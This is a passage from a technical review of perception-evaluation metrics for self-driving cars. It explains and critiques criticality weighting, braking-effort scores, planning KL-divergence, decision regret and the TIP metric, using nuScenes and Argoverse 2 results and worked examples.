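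They tested nine detectors on nuScenes cars with 1,500 combinations of limits. When they matched boxes within 0.5 metres, 567 combinations ranked the detectors differently from ordinary average precision. When they matched within 4 metres, 1,425 did. Many of the detectors had similar scores, so small changes could reorder them. In one setting, the detector with the highest average precision lost first place to one that had been 0.2 percentage points behind, and the new gap was 0.4 points. The number of reversals mostly shows that the choice of limits matters, and they leave that choice to whoever knows how the car will be used.

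Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, also tested whether the weights were useful to a planner. On ten nuScenes scenes, discarding detections with low criticality brought a planner's output closer to its output from ground truth. Keeping every highly critical detection, however low its confidence, made the output worse on average because it let in more phantom objects. In one scene, though, it recovered a bus that the detector had reported with too little confidence.

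The 2022 model gives a pedestrian and a lorry the same weight if they move in the same way. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies criticality by an estimate of injury severity. It bases criticality on the time to a collision or near miss, using a smooth curve that falls from almost 1 at one second to almost 0 at four. Pedestrians can change direction suddenly, so any pedestrian within the distance they could walk in four seconds gets a criticality of 1. Statistical models of real accidents estimate severity from impact speed and, for pedestrians, age.

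In EPSM's object score, the worst miss counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, and the next worst counts four times as much. This is a compromise between averaging, which can hide one terrible miss among many good detections, and Volk and colleagues' method, which counts only the worst miss. EPSM then combines the object score with a lane detection score. The combined score stays close to the lower of the two, and drops further if the car misses an object in the lane it has identified as its own.

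In one example, a simulated detector misses a car approaching an intersection from the left. The object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the car gets closer, while F1, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Gamerdinger and colleagues evaluated the metric on 159 accident scenarios, using statistical models of sensor error rather than real detectors. The example shows that the metric responds to an approaching hazard as intended, but not that it would score the safer of two real detectors higher. The object safety score is designed mainly to penalize missed objects and has no term for the braking a false detection might cause.

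### Braking and steering effort

A criticality score of 0.7 has no physical meaning. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures errors by the braking or steering they would require, with different metrics for phantom detections and missed objects.

Their starting point is the braking needed to avoid hitting an object ahead. The car covers some of the gap before it reacts, and has to lose all of its closing speed in what remains. For an object at constant speed, this gives:

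**required braking = (closing speed)² ÷ [2 × (range − closing speed × reaction time)]**

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second and the detector reports a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 2.4 metres before braking, which leaves 22.6 metres. The required braking is the speed squared divided by twice the remaining distance, 64 ÷ 45.2, or about 1.4 m/s², which is mild. If the phantom were 10 metres ahead, the car would need 4.2 m/s². At 16 metres per second and the original 25 metres, it would need 6.3 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. These distances are measured to the object's centre, so the real gap is shorter and the required braking somewhat higher.

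*False Speed Reduction* (FSR) measures how much speed the car would lose if it braked for a phantom as long as the phantom lasted. It multiplies the average required braking by the phantom's duration, giving a result in metres per second. On nuScenes, one phantom stayed about 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It never required more than 1.6 metres per second squared of braking, but its FSR was 7.2 metres per second, or 26 kilometres an hour. In another scene, a phantom that required gentle braking for 24 frames had nearly twice the FSR of one that required hard braking for three frames.

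FSR is better read as an index than as a literal loss of speed. The recorded car never brakes for the phantom, so the formula counts the same closing speed again in every frame. The worst phantom on nuScenes had an FSR of 200 metres per second, far more than any car could lose. The average also leaves out frames that require no braking, but the duration includes them. If a phantom lasts five seconds and requires braking of 2 metres per second squared in only one of its ten frames, its FSR is 10 metres per second, whereas adding up the speed reduction required in each frame would give 1.

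*Maximum Deceleration Rate* (MDR) is the hardest braking that a missed object would have required at any moment during the miss, capped at 10 metres per second squared. It uses the peak because a single moment can be enough to cause a crash. It also accounts for the missed object's acceleration, so a car ahead that has started braking can raise the MDR before the gap begins to close.

*Lateral Evasion Acceleration* (LEA) is the smallest sideways acceleration that would steer the ego vehicle clear of an object. Two cars 1.8 metres wide need their centres 2.3 metres apart to pass with half a metre between them. If the object is directly ahead and the car has two seconds to steer after reacting, it needs 2 × 2.3 ÷ 2², or about 1.2 metres per second squared. In one nuScenes scene, BEVFusion missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. The MDR reached its limit of 10, but the LEA was only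 about 0.5, equivalent to a gentle lane change. LEA doesn't account for whether the next lane is free, so a low value doesn't prove that the car had a safe way out.

### Results on nuScenes and Argoverse 2

Kaul and colleagues compared three systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. One paired a lidar detector with AB3DMOT, a tracker that estimates speeds from successive positions. The other two, CenterPoint (also based on lidar) and BEVFusion, predict speeds directly. The table gives the results for cars. Each track is one object or phantom followed over time.

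| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes** | | | |
| Phantom tracks | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Total FSR (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| Missed tracks | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Total MDR (m/s²) | 7,550 | 8,247 | 9,766 |
| **Argoverse 2** | | | |
| Phantom tracks | 56,614 | 108,054 | 7,490 |
| Total FSR (m/s) | 5,315 | 12,025 | 1,780 |
| Missed tracks | 9,074 | 8,162 | 8,617 |
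| Total MDR (m/s²) | 21,214 | 16,419 | 19,261 |

On nuScenes, AB3DMOT had fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer and caused about 50% more braking in total. Counting false positives would have ranked the two the other way round. On Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT had about half as many phantoms as CenterPoint and less than half the total braking, so the two rankings agreed. BEVFusion's phantoms caused by far the least braking on both datasets, but on nuScenes it also scored worst on misses.

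These differences may come partly from using the same minimum confidence of 0.1 for all three systems, since a score of 0.1 does not mean the same thing in each. Kaul and colleagues therefore don't claim that one system is better than another in general.

The paper classes a miss as critical if it would require braking of at least 4 metres per second squared, and a phantom as critical if its FSR is at least 2.5 metres per second. It reports that 65% to 93% of errors fell below its criticality thresholds.

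### Why many of the critical misses were harmless

Some of the remaining errors are not dangerous either, because they involve objects the car would never hit. The braking formula can't exclude these objects because it only considers distance along the ego vehicle's heading, so Kaul and colleagues filter them out by reachability. They draw an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position, enlarge it over time to allow for acceleration and steering, and keep any object whose ellipse overlaps the ego vehicle's within five seconds.

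The filter does not use lanes, road edges or traffic rules. It allows each vehicle to accelerate sideways at up to 2 metres per second squared, so after five seconds each ellipse extends about 26 metres to either side. An oncoming car on the far side of the road easily passes the filter, and the formula then treats it as if it were straight ahead and closing fast. The filter kept 98% of misses and 93% of phantoms. Among the critical car misses on nuScenes, about 90% stayed at least 1.75 metres to the side of the ego vehicle's path, and the median sideways offset was more than 20 metres. The three systems together had 2,379 critical car misses, so around 240 were in or near the path.

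This also weakens the evidence that MDR finds hazards other metrics overlook. Of the misses with an MDR above 3, 32% had a time to collision of more than four seconds, so a filter based on time to collision would probably have ignored them. But many of these may have been cars on the other side of the road. MDR's correlation with an older measure of required braking was only 0.30 under the reachability filter, but 0.68 under a stricter filter that checks whether the vehicles' predicted outlines overlap. But the stricter filter follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, so it can discard a car that is about to turn. It kept only 2% of misses and 1% of phantoms.

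Box matching can also create critical errors, because the evaluation requires a predicted box to be within 2 metres of the real object. A box 2.1 metres away counts as a miss, even though a planner might have responded to it well.

Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify that a system is safe. An engineer could use them to cut tens of thousands of errors to a few thousand, then discard the irrelevant ones with a map or by eye. The paper proposes a filter based on the map or the car's route as the next step. A route filter would remove most of the oncoming cars, but it depends on knowing the ego vehicle's planned path, which the planner decides.

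## Comparing the plan made from detections with the plan made from the truth

Running a planner removes the need to guess which objects are on the car's route. *Planning KL-divergence* (PKL), which Philion and colleagues introduced in 2020, runs the same planner on the ground truth and on the detector's output for a recorded scene, and measures how much the two results differ. If the detector misses an oncoming car that wouldn't have affected the plan, the results are nearly identical and the miss barely raises the score. Nobody has to choose a distance limit or a braking formula, because the planner learns from recorded driving which objects matter.

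### KL divergence

The planner in PKL outputs probabilities instead of a single path. KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let P be the planner's probabilities given the true objects and Q its probabilities given the detected ones. Then:

**KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))**

The result is 0 when P and Q are the same. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero for an outcome that is likely under P.

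Suppose the planner has only two options, going and stopping, and gives "go" a probability of 0.9 on the ground truth. A phantom directly ahead lowers this to 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car, and the probability of "go" only falls to 0.89, the divergence is about 0.0005. The phantom counts more than 3,000 times as much as the miss, while a simple count of errors would treat them as equal.

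The order of P and Q matters. If a half-hidden pedestrian would give the planner a 10% chance of stopping, but the detector misses her and the chance falls to 0.1%, the divergence is 0.37. If the street is clear and a false detection raises the chance from 0.1% to 10%, the divergence is 0.10. PKL therefore penalizes detection errors that remove a small chance of stopping more than errors that add one, which is reasonable for safety.

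This doesn't hold for larger errors. If a car is braking ahead, the right plan might be "stop" with a probability of 0.9, and a detector that misses the car might lower that to 0.1. The divergence is again 1.76, the same as for the phantom, though the phantom causes a needless stop and the missed car may cause a crash. Ceccarelli and Montecchi warn that PKL measures only the distance from the ground-truth plan, not whether a trajectory is safe.

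### Why PKL needs only one car's plan

Philion and colleagues start from a more ambitious quantity, the joint probability of where every road user will be over the next few seconds. They ask how it would change if the ego vehicle's perception had errors and everyone else's were perfect. Computing this directly would require a model of how all the road users respond to each other, so the derivation makes three simplifying assumptions:

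- Nobody reacts to new events. All road users act on what they observed at the start.
- Road users act independently. This follows from the first assumption, because nobody observes what the others do next.
- A vehicle's position at one moment is independent of its position at the next.

With the first two assumptions, the joint probability becomes a product with one factor for each road user. Everyone except the ego vehicle has the same observations in both cases, so their factors cancel when P is divided by Q. Only the ego vehicle's predicted positions remain. The third assumption turns the divergence into a simple sum:

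**PKL = sum over future moments of KL(positions given the true objects ‖ positions given the detected objects)**

If the phantom in the example changed the probabilities that much at every quarter-second for four seconds, the total would exceed 25.

The paper calls the first assumption the most important and defends its use over short periods because good perception should let a car anticipate what is coming. But the assumption leaves out situations in which other people's reactions decide the outcome. If the ego vehicle fails to detect a car and starts to pull out in front of it, the other driver may or may not brake in time, and PKL is the same either way. The assumption also makes PKL treat the ego vehicle as committed to a plan for four seconds. A real planner would replace the plan within a fraction of a second, and by then the detections might be correct.

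The third assumption is made for convenience. The planner produces a separate map of likely positions for each moment, and nothing links the maps into a path.

### The planner behind the score

Philion and colleagues' planner is a neural network that imitates recorded drivers. It divides the area from 17 metres behind the car to 60 metres ahead, and 38.5 metres to each side, into squares 30 centimetres wide. For each quarter-second over the next four seconds, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each square. Its input is eight simple images of the scene from above. Three show pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks from the map, and five show the outlines of the detected objects at half-second intervals over the past two seconds.

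Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to the squares where vehicles went. Philion and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million trajectories, from every labelled car that moved in the nuScenes training set, and tested it on 4,135 trajectories of the ego vehicle. The position it predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 metres from the true one, compared with 1.47 metres when it was trained on the ego vehicle alone. The most likely square was correct 19% of the time. Philion and colleagues claim only that the planner is good enough to produce sensible rankings.

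The choice of input limits which errors affect PKL. None of the eight images shows an object's class, so a wrong label makes no difference unless the outline changes too. Uber's detector kept changing its label for the pedestrian in Tempe. If a detector had done the same but outlined her correctly, its PKL would have been zero. The input also excludes speed and traffic lights, so the network has to infer speed from how an outline moves between images, and can infer a red light only from how other traffic behaves.

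Once somebody has trained a planner, anyone can reuse it. The documentation for the public PKL software, *planning centric metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020), estimates about 24 hours of training on one graphics card and supplies a trained version. For reference, it also reports that a detector that found nothing had a mean PKL of 54.6 and a median of 13.1 on a small trial portion of nuScenes. Scores for individual moments ranged from 0.3 to 257, so a few bad moments account for much of the mean. Such reference points are necessary because, as Deng and colleagues object, the size of a PKL score is hard to interpret, and a different planner would produce different numbers.

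### Which errors raise PKL

Philion and colleagues first checked that PKL gets worse when detections do. They added random errors to the positions, headings and sizes of objects in the nuScenes ground truth, deleted objects at random, and inserted objects that weren't there. Both NDS and PKL got worse as each kind of error increased. PKL was more sensitive than NDS to heading errors, probably because a car's heading is a strong clue to where it will go next. Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to heading by design, whereas the PKL planner learned to do so from recorded driving.

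The next experiment kept the number of errors roughly constant and varied which objects were missing. The team deleted five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance from the ego vehicle in one series of tests and by speed in another. PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while NDS stayed roughly the same. Geometric metrics can produce the same pattern, but only if their formulas explicitly include distance and speed.

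PKL can also show how much missing a single object matters, if the object is deleted from a scene and the score is recomputed. The objects that mattered most were not always the nearest, which a metric based on distance alone could not reproduce. To test phantom objects, the team placed a false object one metre square at each point on a grid around the car and coloured the grid by the resulting PKL. The worst places were mostly along the car's most likely path. A map like this could have helped with the oncoming cars that made up so many of Kaul and colleagues' critical misses, since it depends on where the ego vehicle is going.

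*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses a similar idea to decide where to focus a detector's processing. It probes a planner with hypothetical objects and selects the regions where an object would change the planner's decision. In tests with two simple planners, this identified when to brake or warn about as well as processing the whole image did, while using 3.6 to 5.1 times fewer pixels. The regions depended on the planner. On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, a collision-warning system made the right decision more often with regions computed for it than with those computed for a braking controller.

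Philion and colleagues also looked at the mistakes of a real detector, MEGVII, which was among the best on nuScenes at the time. At the moment with its worst PKL score, a false detection right in front of the ego vehicle made the truck ahead seem to be reversing, and the planner switched from continuing to stopping. At the moment with its best score, the ego vehicle was waiting at a light, and the detector reported several pedestrians who didn't exist. They had no effect on the plan, so PKL didn't penalize them.

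The second case shows that the metric rests on a narrow definition of driving. Philion and colleagues point out that a robotaxi needs to detect people on the pavement because some of them are its passengers. They present PKL as an alternative to metrics that ignore context, but they do not recommend using it alone.

### The survey

To test whether PKL matched human judgment, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker watched two animations of the same two-second scene, each with different errors, and chose the set of errors that seemed more dangerous. The instructions called the car "Herbie" to encourage sympathy for it. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers' choices matched PKL rather than NDS 79% of the time.

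The team had selected only pairs on which PKL and NDS disagreed. This is an efficient way to compare two metrics, but 79% is not PKL's overall rate of agreement with people. If PKL and NDS usually agree, the survey left out most cases.

The pairs also favoured PKL. Every animation had the same level of noise: position and size errors of around 10 centimetres, heading errors of around 4 degrees, a 5% chance of missing each object and exactly one phantom per frame. Errors of 10 centimetres are hard to see in a short clip, so the visible differences would mostly have been which objects were missing and where the phantom was. NDS is designed to ignore both. A simple rule like "the closer phantom is worse" might have done just as well against NDS, but the survey did not include one. NDS was at a further disadvantage because it is defined for a whole dataset, so the team had to adapt it to short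 clips by averaging only over the classes present.

Some workers clearly understood the task. One described a phantom well, writing that "something isn't in Herbie's path but it thinks something is". Others wrote that Herbie had run into an object or was about to have a head-on collision. Philion and colleagues concede that it's not clear everyone understood what they were judging.

Even careful answers from lay people can only show whether a metric matches common sense about danger. This is useful because a metric that most people found absurd would need a good explanation. But nobody in the survey saw a car drive using either set of detections, and people are probably poor judges of errors that are hard to see, such as a speed estimate that lags when the car ahead brakes. Testing whether PKL predicts crashes requires comparing it with results from actual or simulated driving.

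### Re-scoring the nuScenes entries

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) computed PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The study was a collaboration between Philion's team and Motional, the company behind nuScenes, so none of the researchers was disinterested.

PKL was somewhat correlated with mAP across the entries. Some correlation is expected, since a detector that finds more of the objects usually gives the planner a better picture of the road. But because the correlation is only partial, the two metrics can rank particular detectors differently, and a developer then has to decide which one to trust.

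PKL also depends on how demanding the scene is, not just on how good the detector is. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) notes that Guo and colleagues found that PKL worsened rapidly as the number of cars in a scene increased. This matters less when two detectors face the same scenes, but it complicates comparisons across conditions. If fewer vehicles were on the road at night, for example, a detector's PKL could improve after dark even if it missed a larger share of the objects.

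### The confidence threshold

Unlike mAP, PKL also requires choosing a minimum confidence for detections, because the planner needs one definite list of objects. Using the same threshold for every detector would be unfair, because their confidence scores aren't comparable. For each detector, Guo and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi instead searched for the setting with the best PKL for each of two detectors, REG and FCOS3D. They used only ten nuScenes scenes because the calculation is slow.

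| | REG | FCOS3D |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Best median PKL (lower is better) | 22.7 | 0.99 |
| Minimum confidence for best median | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Best mean PKL (lower is better) | 79.0 | 4.1 |
| Minimum confidence for best mean | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The best setting for one detector was more than twice the best setting for the other. For FCOS3D, the best setting also depended on whether the goal was good results at a typical moment or a good average, which gives more weight to the worst moments.

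This sensitivity can help a company choose the minimum confidence for detections, which it has to do before using its detector in a car. mAP doesn't help with that choice. PKL scores the list of objects the planner will receive, so an engineer can use it to compare settings.

The gap between the detectors is harder to explain. REG had the higher average precision but by far the worse PKL. Ceccarelli and Montecchi attribute this to errors in size, heading and speed, which average precision largely ignores. But REG's mean PKL of 79.0 is even higher than the 54.6 that the PKL software's documentation gives for reporting nothing. The two figures come from different scenes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that this planner might have come closer to the right plan with an empty list than with REG's detections. The scores alone don't show whether this reflects a real weakness of REG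 or a planner that reacts badly to certain errors that a better one would tolerate.

### PKL and the Object Criticality Model

If PKL and a geometric metric both measured danger well, they should mostly agree. Rønnestad and colleagues tested this by comparing PKL with the Object Criticality Model, a geometric method that weights objects by distance, closest pass and time to collision. Two of the three researchers had created the model. The team ran a lidar detector called SSN on 1,000 randomly chosen moments from nuScenes, considered only cars, and combined the Object Criticality Model's weighted precision and recall into one F1 score.

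They then repeated the comparison with deliberate errors near the ego vehicle. In one version, they deleted up to three nearby cars from the detector's output. In another, they added up to three phantom cars, each within 5 metres to the side of the ego vehicle and between 10 metres behind it and 30 metres ahead.

The metrics agreed only weakly. Their rank correlation (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship) was 0.32 on the detector's original output, 0.33 with the extra misses and 0.25 with the extra phantoms. In scenes with no more than four cars, it rose to 0.60 with the extra misses but fell to 0.20 with the extra phantoms. Both metrics got worse as the number of nearby errors increased, but phantoms had more effect on PKL and misses had more effect on the criticality score.

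The criticality model makes errors easier to diagnose than PKL does, because its precision mainly reflects phantoms and its recall reflects misses, while PKL combines both in one number. A developer can still find which error raised PKL by deleting or adding objects one at a time, as Philion and colleagues did, but this requires running the planner many times.

One scene shows how differently the metrics can behave. The ego vehicle is turning right at an intersection, and two cars coming from its right cross ahead of it. Rønnestad and colleagues scored PointPillars and SSN on this scene, then added a phantom car near the ego vehicle and, separately, deleted the nearest real car.

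| | PointPillars | SSN |
|---|---|---|
| **PKL (lower is better)** | | |
| Original detections | 0.68 | 3.67 |
| Phantom added | 20.74 | 5.17 |
| Nearest car deleted | 4.50 | 3.31 |
| **Criticality-weighted F1 (higher is better)** | | |
| Original detections | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Phantom added | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Nearest car deleted | 0.56 | 0.80 |

PointPillars reported two phantom objects almost directly in front of the ego vehicle. The criticality model penalised them heavily, but PKL barely changed, so the two metrics ranked the detectors differently. Adding a third phantom raised PointPillars' PKL from 0.68 to 20.74. Rønnestad and colleagues suggest that the three phantoms together changed the plan in a way that the first two had not. How much an error matters can therefore depend heavily on the other errors in the scene, and a metric that weights each object separately can't capture this.

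The result for SSN is stranger, because deleting the nearest car, which was turning across the intersection just in front of the ego vehicle, slightly improved its PKL. The plan made without the car was closer to the ground-truth plan than the plan made with it. Deleting the car may have partly cancelled an existing error, perhaps because SSN had placed the car slightly wrong. The improvement is legitimate for a metric that compares plans, but a detector tuned to this scene would learn to ignore the nearest moving car. Averaging over many scenes makes such coincidences less important.

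Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both metrics indicate safety and developers should use them together. Their experiments support this only in that both metrics respond to errors close to the car. One can't tell from a weak correlation between two metrics which is right, and the study had no independent measure of danger to compare either metric with. The team left a comparison with human judgements to future work.

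### Who uses PKL

nuScenes is the main public benchmark to have adopted PKL. In *Implementing Planning KL-Divergence*, a short description of their software, Philion and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nuScenes was adding the metric to its detection leaderboard, and they hoped that others would follow. nuScenes did add it, but mAP and NDS are still the headline figures.

Practical obstacles probably contribute to this. PKL is in a separate software package and does not appear in the list of changes or the list of required packages for nuScenes' own evaluation software, *nuscenes-devkit 1.2.0* (Caesar, Beijbom and colleagues, 2025). A team that tests its detector on the validation scenes gets mAP and NDS from the standard tools but has to do extra work to get PKL. Reviewers and readers expect the standard figures, so the team has little reason to do that work unless its detector happens to score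 well on PKL.

There is little public evidence that companies use PKL to decide whether a detector is ready for the road. Philion's team included researchers at NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated cars, and Motional took part in the re-scoring study, but this does not show that either company relies on PKL for its own vehicles. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), by Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues at the driving-software company Five AI, cited PKL as a way to find important perception failures without a simulator, but its own tests used a simulator.

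A company with its own planner could apply the same method without PKL by running that planner on the ground truth and on the detections, then comparing the two plans. This would avoid relying on a stand-in planner trained on nuScenes. Many production planners output a single trajectory, and for those the company would need a different measure of the gap, such as the difference in position or braking. It would also have to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and whether a plan that differs from the ground-truth plan is actually worse.

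## Weighting errors by what they cost the planner

PKL compares plans, so it measures how much an error changes the car's movements, which can be a poor guide to the harm the error does. Li and Yang (2023) illustrate the problem with traffic cones in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*. If a detector reports a cone that isn't there, the car may take a long detour around it, which changes the plan greatly but delays the passengers by only a few seconds. A different error might barely change the plan, yet make the car swerve slightly and hit a real cone.

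A perception error can change the car's plan without making it worse, as when the car could pass an obstacle equally well on either side. Some metrics therefore weight an error by the costs and benefits that a planner assigns to its options.

### Expected utility and decision regret

Many planners give each possible action a *utility*, a number for how good its outcome would be. A typical utility function subtracts points for collisions, hard braking, breaking traffic rules and delay. The planner can't be certain what is around the car, so it averages over the possibilities:

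**expected utility of an action = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × utility of the action in it)**

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Hitting her has a utility of −1,000, braking hard has a utility of −5 whatever she does, and driving on has a utility of 0 if she stays put. The expected utility of driving on is 0.1 × −1,000, or −100, so the planner brakes.

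*Decision regret* is the utility lost by acting on a wrong perception output:

**decision regret = utility of the best action − utility of the action chosen from the perception output**

Both utilities are for the real situation. Regret is zero if the error doesn't change the choice, or if the new choice is just as good. If a detour loses 1 point and hitting a cone loses 10, the phantom cone causes a regret of 1 and the swerve causes a regret of 10. *DFF* (2025) credits the measure to Elmachtoub and Grigas, who introduced it in 2022 for systems that predict unknown quantities and then use the predictions to optimise a decision.

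Better detection can increase regret. Pham and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran one detector on 3,376 nuScenes images at two resolutions and passed both sets of detections to a simple braking controller. They scored each command against what the real scene required. The best possible command is the same at both resolutions, so any difference in the score is a difference in regret. In one test, the higher resolution changed the score on 141 images and made it worse on 50 of them. On about three-quarters of those 50, the controller reacted to a phantom object that the detector reported at the higher resolution.

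Regret is hard to compare between situations. In one simulation from *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024), a car expected a stopped truck to move off, changed lanes and crashed. In another, a car swerved sharply at an intersection to avoid nearby traffic. The two had almost the same regret, 11.4 and 11.7, although the crash was clearly worse. Nakamura and colleagues therefore converted the utilities into probabilities, giving better actions exponentially higher probabilities, and subtracted the probability of the chosen action from that of the best one. The crash then scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

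This gives the right order, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Under the formula, an action 11 points worse than the best one has less than a ten-thousandth of the best action's probability. Both new scores are therefore almost equal to the probability of the best action, which depends on how many good alternatives there were. They barely reflect how bad the chosen action was.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether regret identifies errors worth fixing. They retrained a prediction model on the 20 of 76 simulated scenarios with the highest regret. In new high-regret scenarios, this reduced the cost of collisions by 65%, compared with 33% for retraining on 20 random scenarios. The test used only three new scenarios, so the result is suggestive at best.

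### Planning sensitivity

Calculating regret requires a planner to choose the actions. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, avoid this by learning what human drivers care about. They describe driving with a cost function, which works like a utility function with the sign reversed. On nuScenes it has six terms:

- distance from the centre of the lane
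- angle to the lane
- distance from the destination
- steering and acceleration effort
- closeness to other road users now
- expected closeness to them over the next three seconds

The total cost is a weighted sum of the six terms. Continuous inverse optimal control finds the weights that best explain the recorded driving, assuming that people drive about as well as they can without drastically changing their path. Using 128 scenes, it gave by far the largest weight to current closeness and almost none to the destination. Ivanovic and Pavone then minimised the cost function to produce new paths. The largest gap between these and the human paths was typically 60 to 70 centimetres in each direction.

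*Planning sensitivity* is how quickly the cost function changes as another road user's position shifts, measured by the size of its gradient with respect to that position. An evaluator can use it to weight any standard error measure.

Ivanovic and Pavone demonstrate this in a simulation of two vehicles approaching head-on, where they learned the cost function from another program's driving. They compare two predictions of the other vehicle's path that are equally far from the truth. One veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90. The other veers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The true path has a sensitivity of 0.57, and the weight is 1 plus any excess over that figure. The dangerous prediction therefore gets a weight of 1.33 and the harmless one a weight of 1, so its weighted error is a third larger. (The paper gives the increase as 25%, which is how much smaller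 the harmless prediction's error is.)

Ivanovic and Pavone scored detectors by dividing the nuScenes matching distance by 1 plus an object's sensitivity, which makes matching stricter for sensitive objects. A position error that would be acceptable for a parked car across the street can then count as a miss for a car directly ahead. The average precision of MEGVII, which Philion and colleagues also examined, fell under this rule, but it could not have risen because the rule never loosens the matching distance. MEGVII's most sensitive errors were false detections right beside the ego vehicle.

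### What a gradient misses

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but many perception errors are large. Li and Yang show how this mismatch can reverse a ranking. Suppose the cost of being near an object is 1 divided by its distance in metres.

| | Object at 1 m, reported at 0.9 m | Object at 2 m, reported at 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the true distance | 1 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × position error | 0.100 | 0.125 |
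| Actual change in cost | 0.111 | 0.100 |

The gradient makes the error on the farther object look worse, but the error on the nearer object changes the cost more.

Misses and phantoms are more of a problem because they aren't slight shifts in an object's position. Ivanovic and Pavone's cost function also has a weakness. Its penalty for closeness is a bell curve, which is flat at the top, so an object reported exactly where the ego vehicle is would have a closeness gradient of zero. Li and Yang found two scenes in which a real detector had placed an object on top of the ego vehicle.

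One alternative is to add or remove whole objects and see whether the planner's action changes. *Check Your Blind Spots*, which adds hypothetical objects, shows that testing objects one at a time isn't enough. If two objects each justify hard braking, removing either one doesn't change the action, but removing both would. And if a phantom object has already made the car brake as hard as it can, adding another object can't reveal the mistake. The paper's method therefore also rechecks the detections that the current action depends on.

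### TIP and the cone example

Li and Yang measure the full effect of an error on the planner's choice. They call their metric TIP, for "transcendental idealism of planner", after Kant's doctrine that people know objects only as their minds present them. TIP starts from the planner's *preference* for one action over another, which is the difference between the two actions' expected utilities.

In their main example, a car 2 metres wide is driving down the middle of a road 6 metres wide. Positions run from −3 metres at the left edge to 3 at the right, so the car will pass over everything between −1 and 1. A cone is somewhere between −3 and −2, safely to the left of the car's path, but the perception module reports it between −1 and 0. Every position within each range is equally likely. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard has a utility of −5, and driving past the cone has a utility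 of 0.

| | True position | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of driving on | 0 | −10 |
| Expected utility of braking hard | −5 | −5 |
| Preference for driving on | +5 | −5 |

The planner brakes when it should have driven on. In reality, driving on has a utility of 0 and braking has a utility of −5, so the regret is 5.

TIP's theory divides a perception error into a *planning-critical* part, which changes the planner's preference, and a *planning-invariant* part, which doesn't. The error is represented as a curve across the road, equal to the reported probability minus the true probability at each point. Here it is +1 per metre between −1 and 0, −1 between −3 and −2, and zero elsewhere. A second curve shows the utility of driving on minus that of braking, which is −5 where the car would hit the cone and +5 where it wouldn't. The planning-critical part is the component of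 the error curve that is a scaled copy of the utility curve.

The calculation resembles finding how much of a diagonal movement is northward:

1. Multiply the two curves and add up the result across the road. This gives 1 × (−5) + (−1) × 5 = −10, which is the change in preference.
2. Square the utility curve and add it up. This gives 25 × 6 = 150.
3. Divide the square of the first result by the second. This gives 100 ÷ 150 = ⅔, the "energy" of the planning-critical part.
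4. Square the error curve and add it up. This gives 1 + 1 = 2, the energy of the whole error.

A third of the error's energy is therefore planning-critical. This part moves probability from outside the car's path to inside it. The other two-thirds concerns details that don't affect the choice, such as which half of the path the cone is in. If the perception module had reported the cone between 0 and 1, the preference would have been the same.

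The planning-critical share of an error's energy does not measure the error's severity. If the true and reported positions were each known to within 10 centimetres instead of a metre, the whole error's energy would rise to 20 and the planning-critical share would fall to a thirtieth. The car would still brake unnecessarily, and the regret would still be 5. Dividing the error is useful mainly because it explains why two equally large errors can have very different effects. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* reaches a similar result for training, where removing the irrelevant parts of a prediction error leaves the direction that reduces regret.

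### From preferences to a score

To compute a TIP score, an evaluator runs the planner on both the ground truth and the perception output and collects every action it considers in either run. The score is the largest drop in preference for the truly best action over any other collected action when the planner uses the perception output instead of the ground truth. The best possible score is 0, and the score in the cone example is −10.

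Some errors get a TIP score of 0 because they only strengthen the planner's preference for the right action. Suppose the cone is somewhere between −1.5 and 1.5, so driving on has a two-thirds chance of hitting it and braking is better by 1.67 points. If the perception module wrongly reports the cone between −0.5 and 0.5, the preference for braking rises to 5 points.

Regret is at most the size of the TIP score if the planner picks the action with the highest expected utility. The planner chooses a worse action only if its preference for the best action over that one falls from a positive number, equal to the regret, to zero or below. The size of the TIP score is at least as large as this drop.

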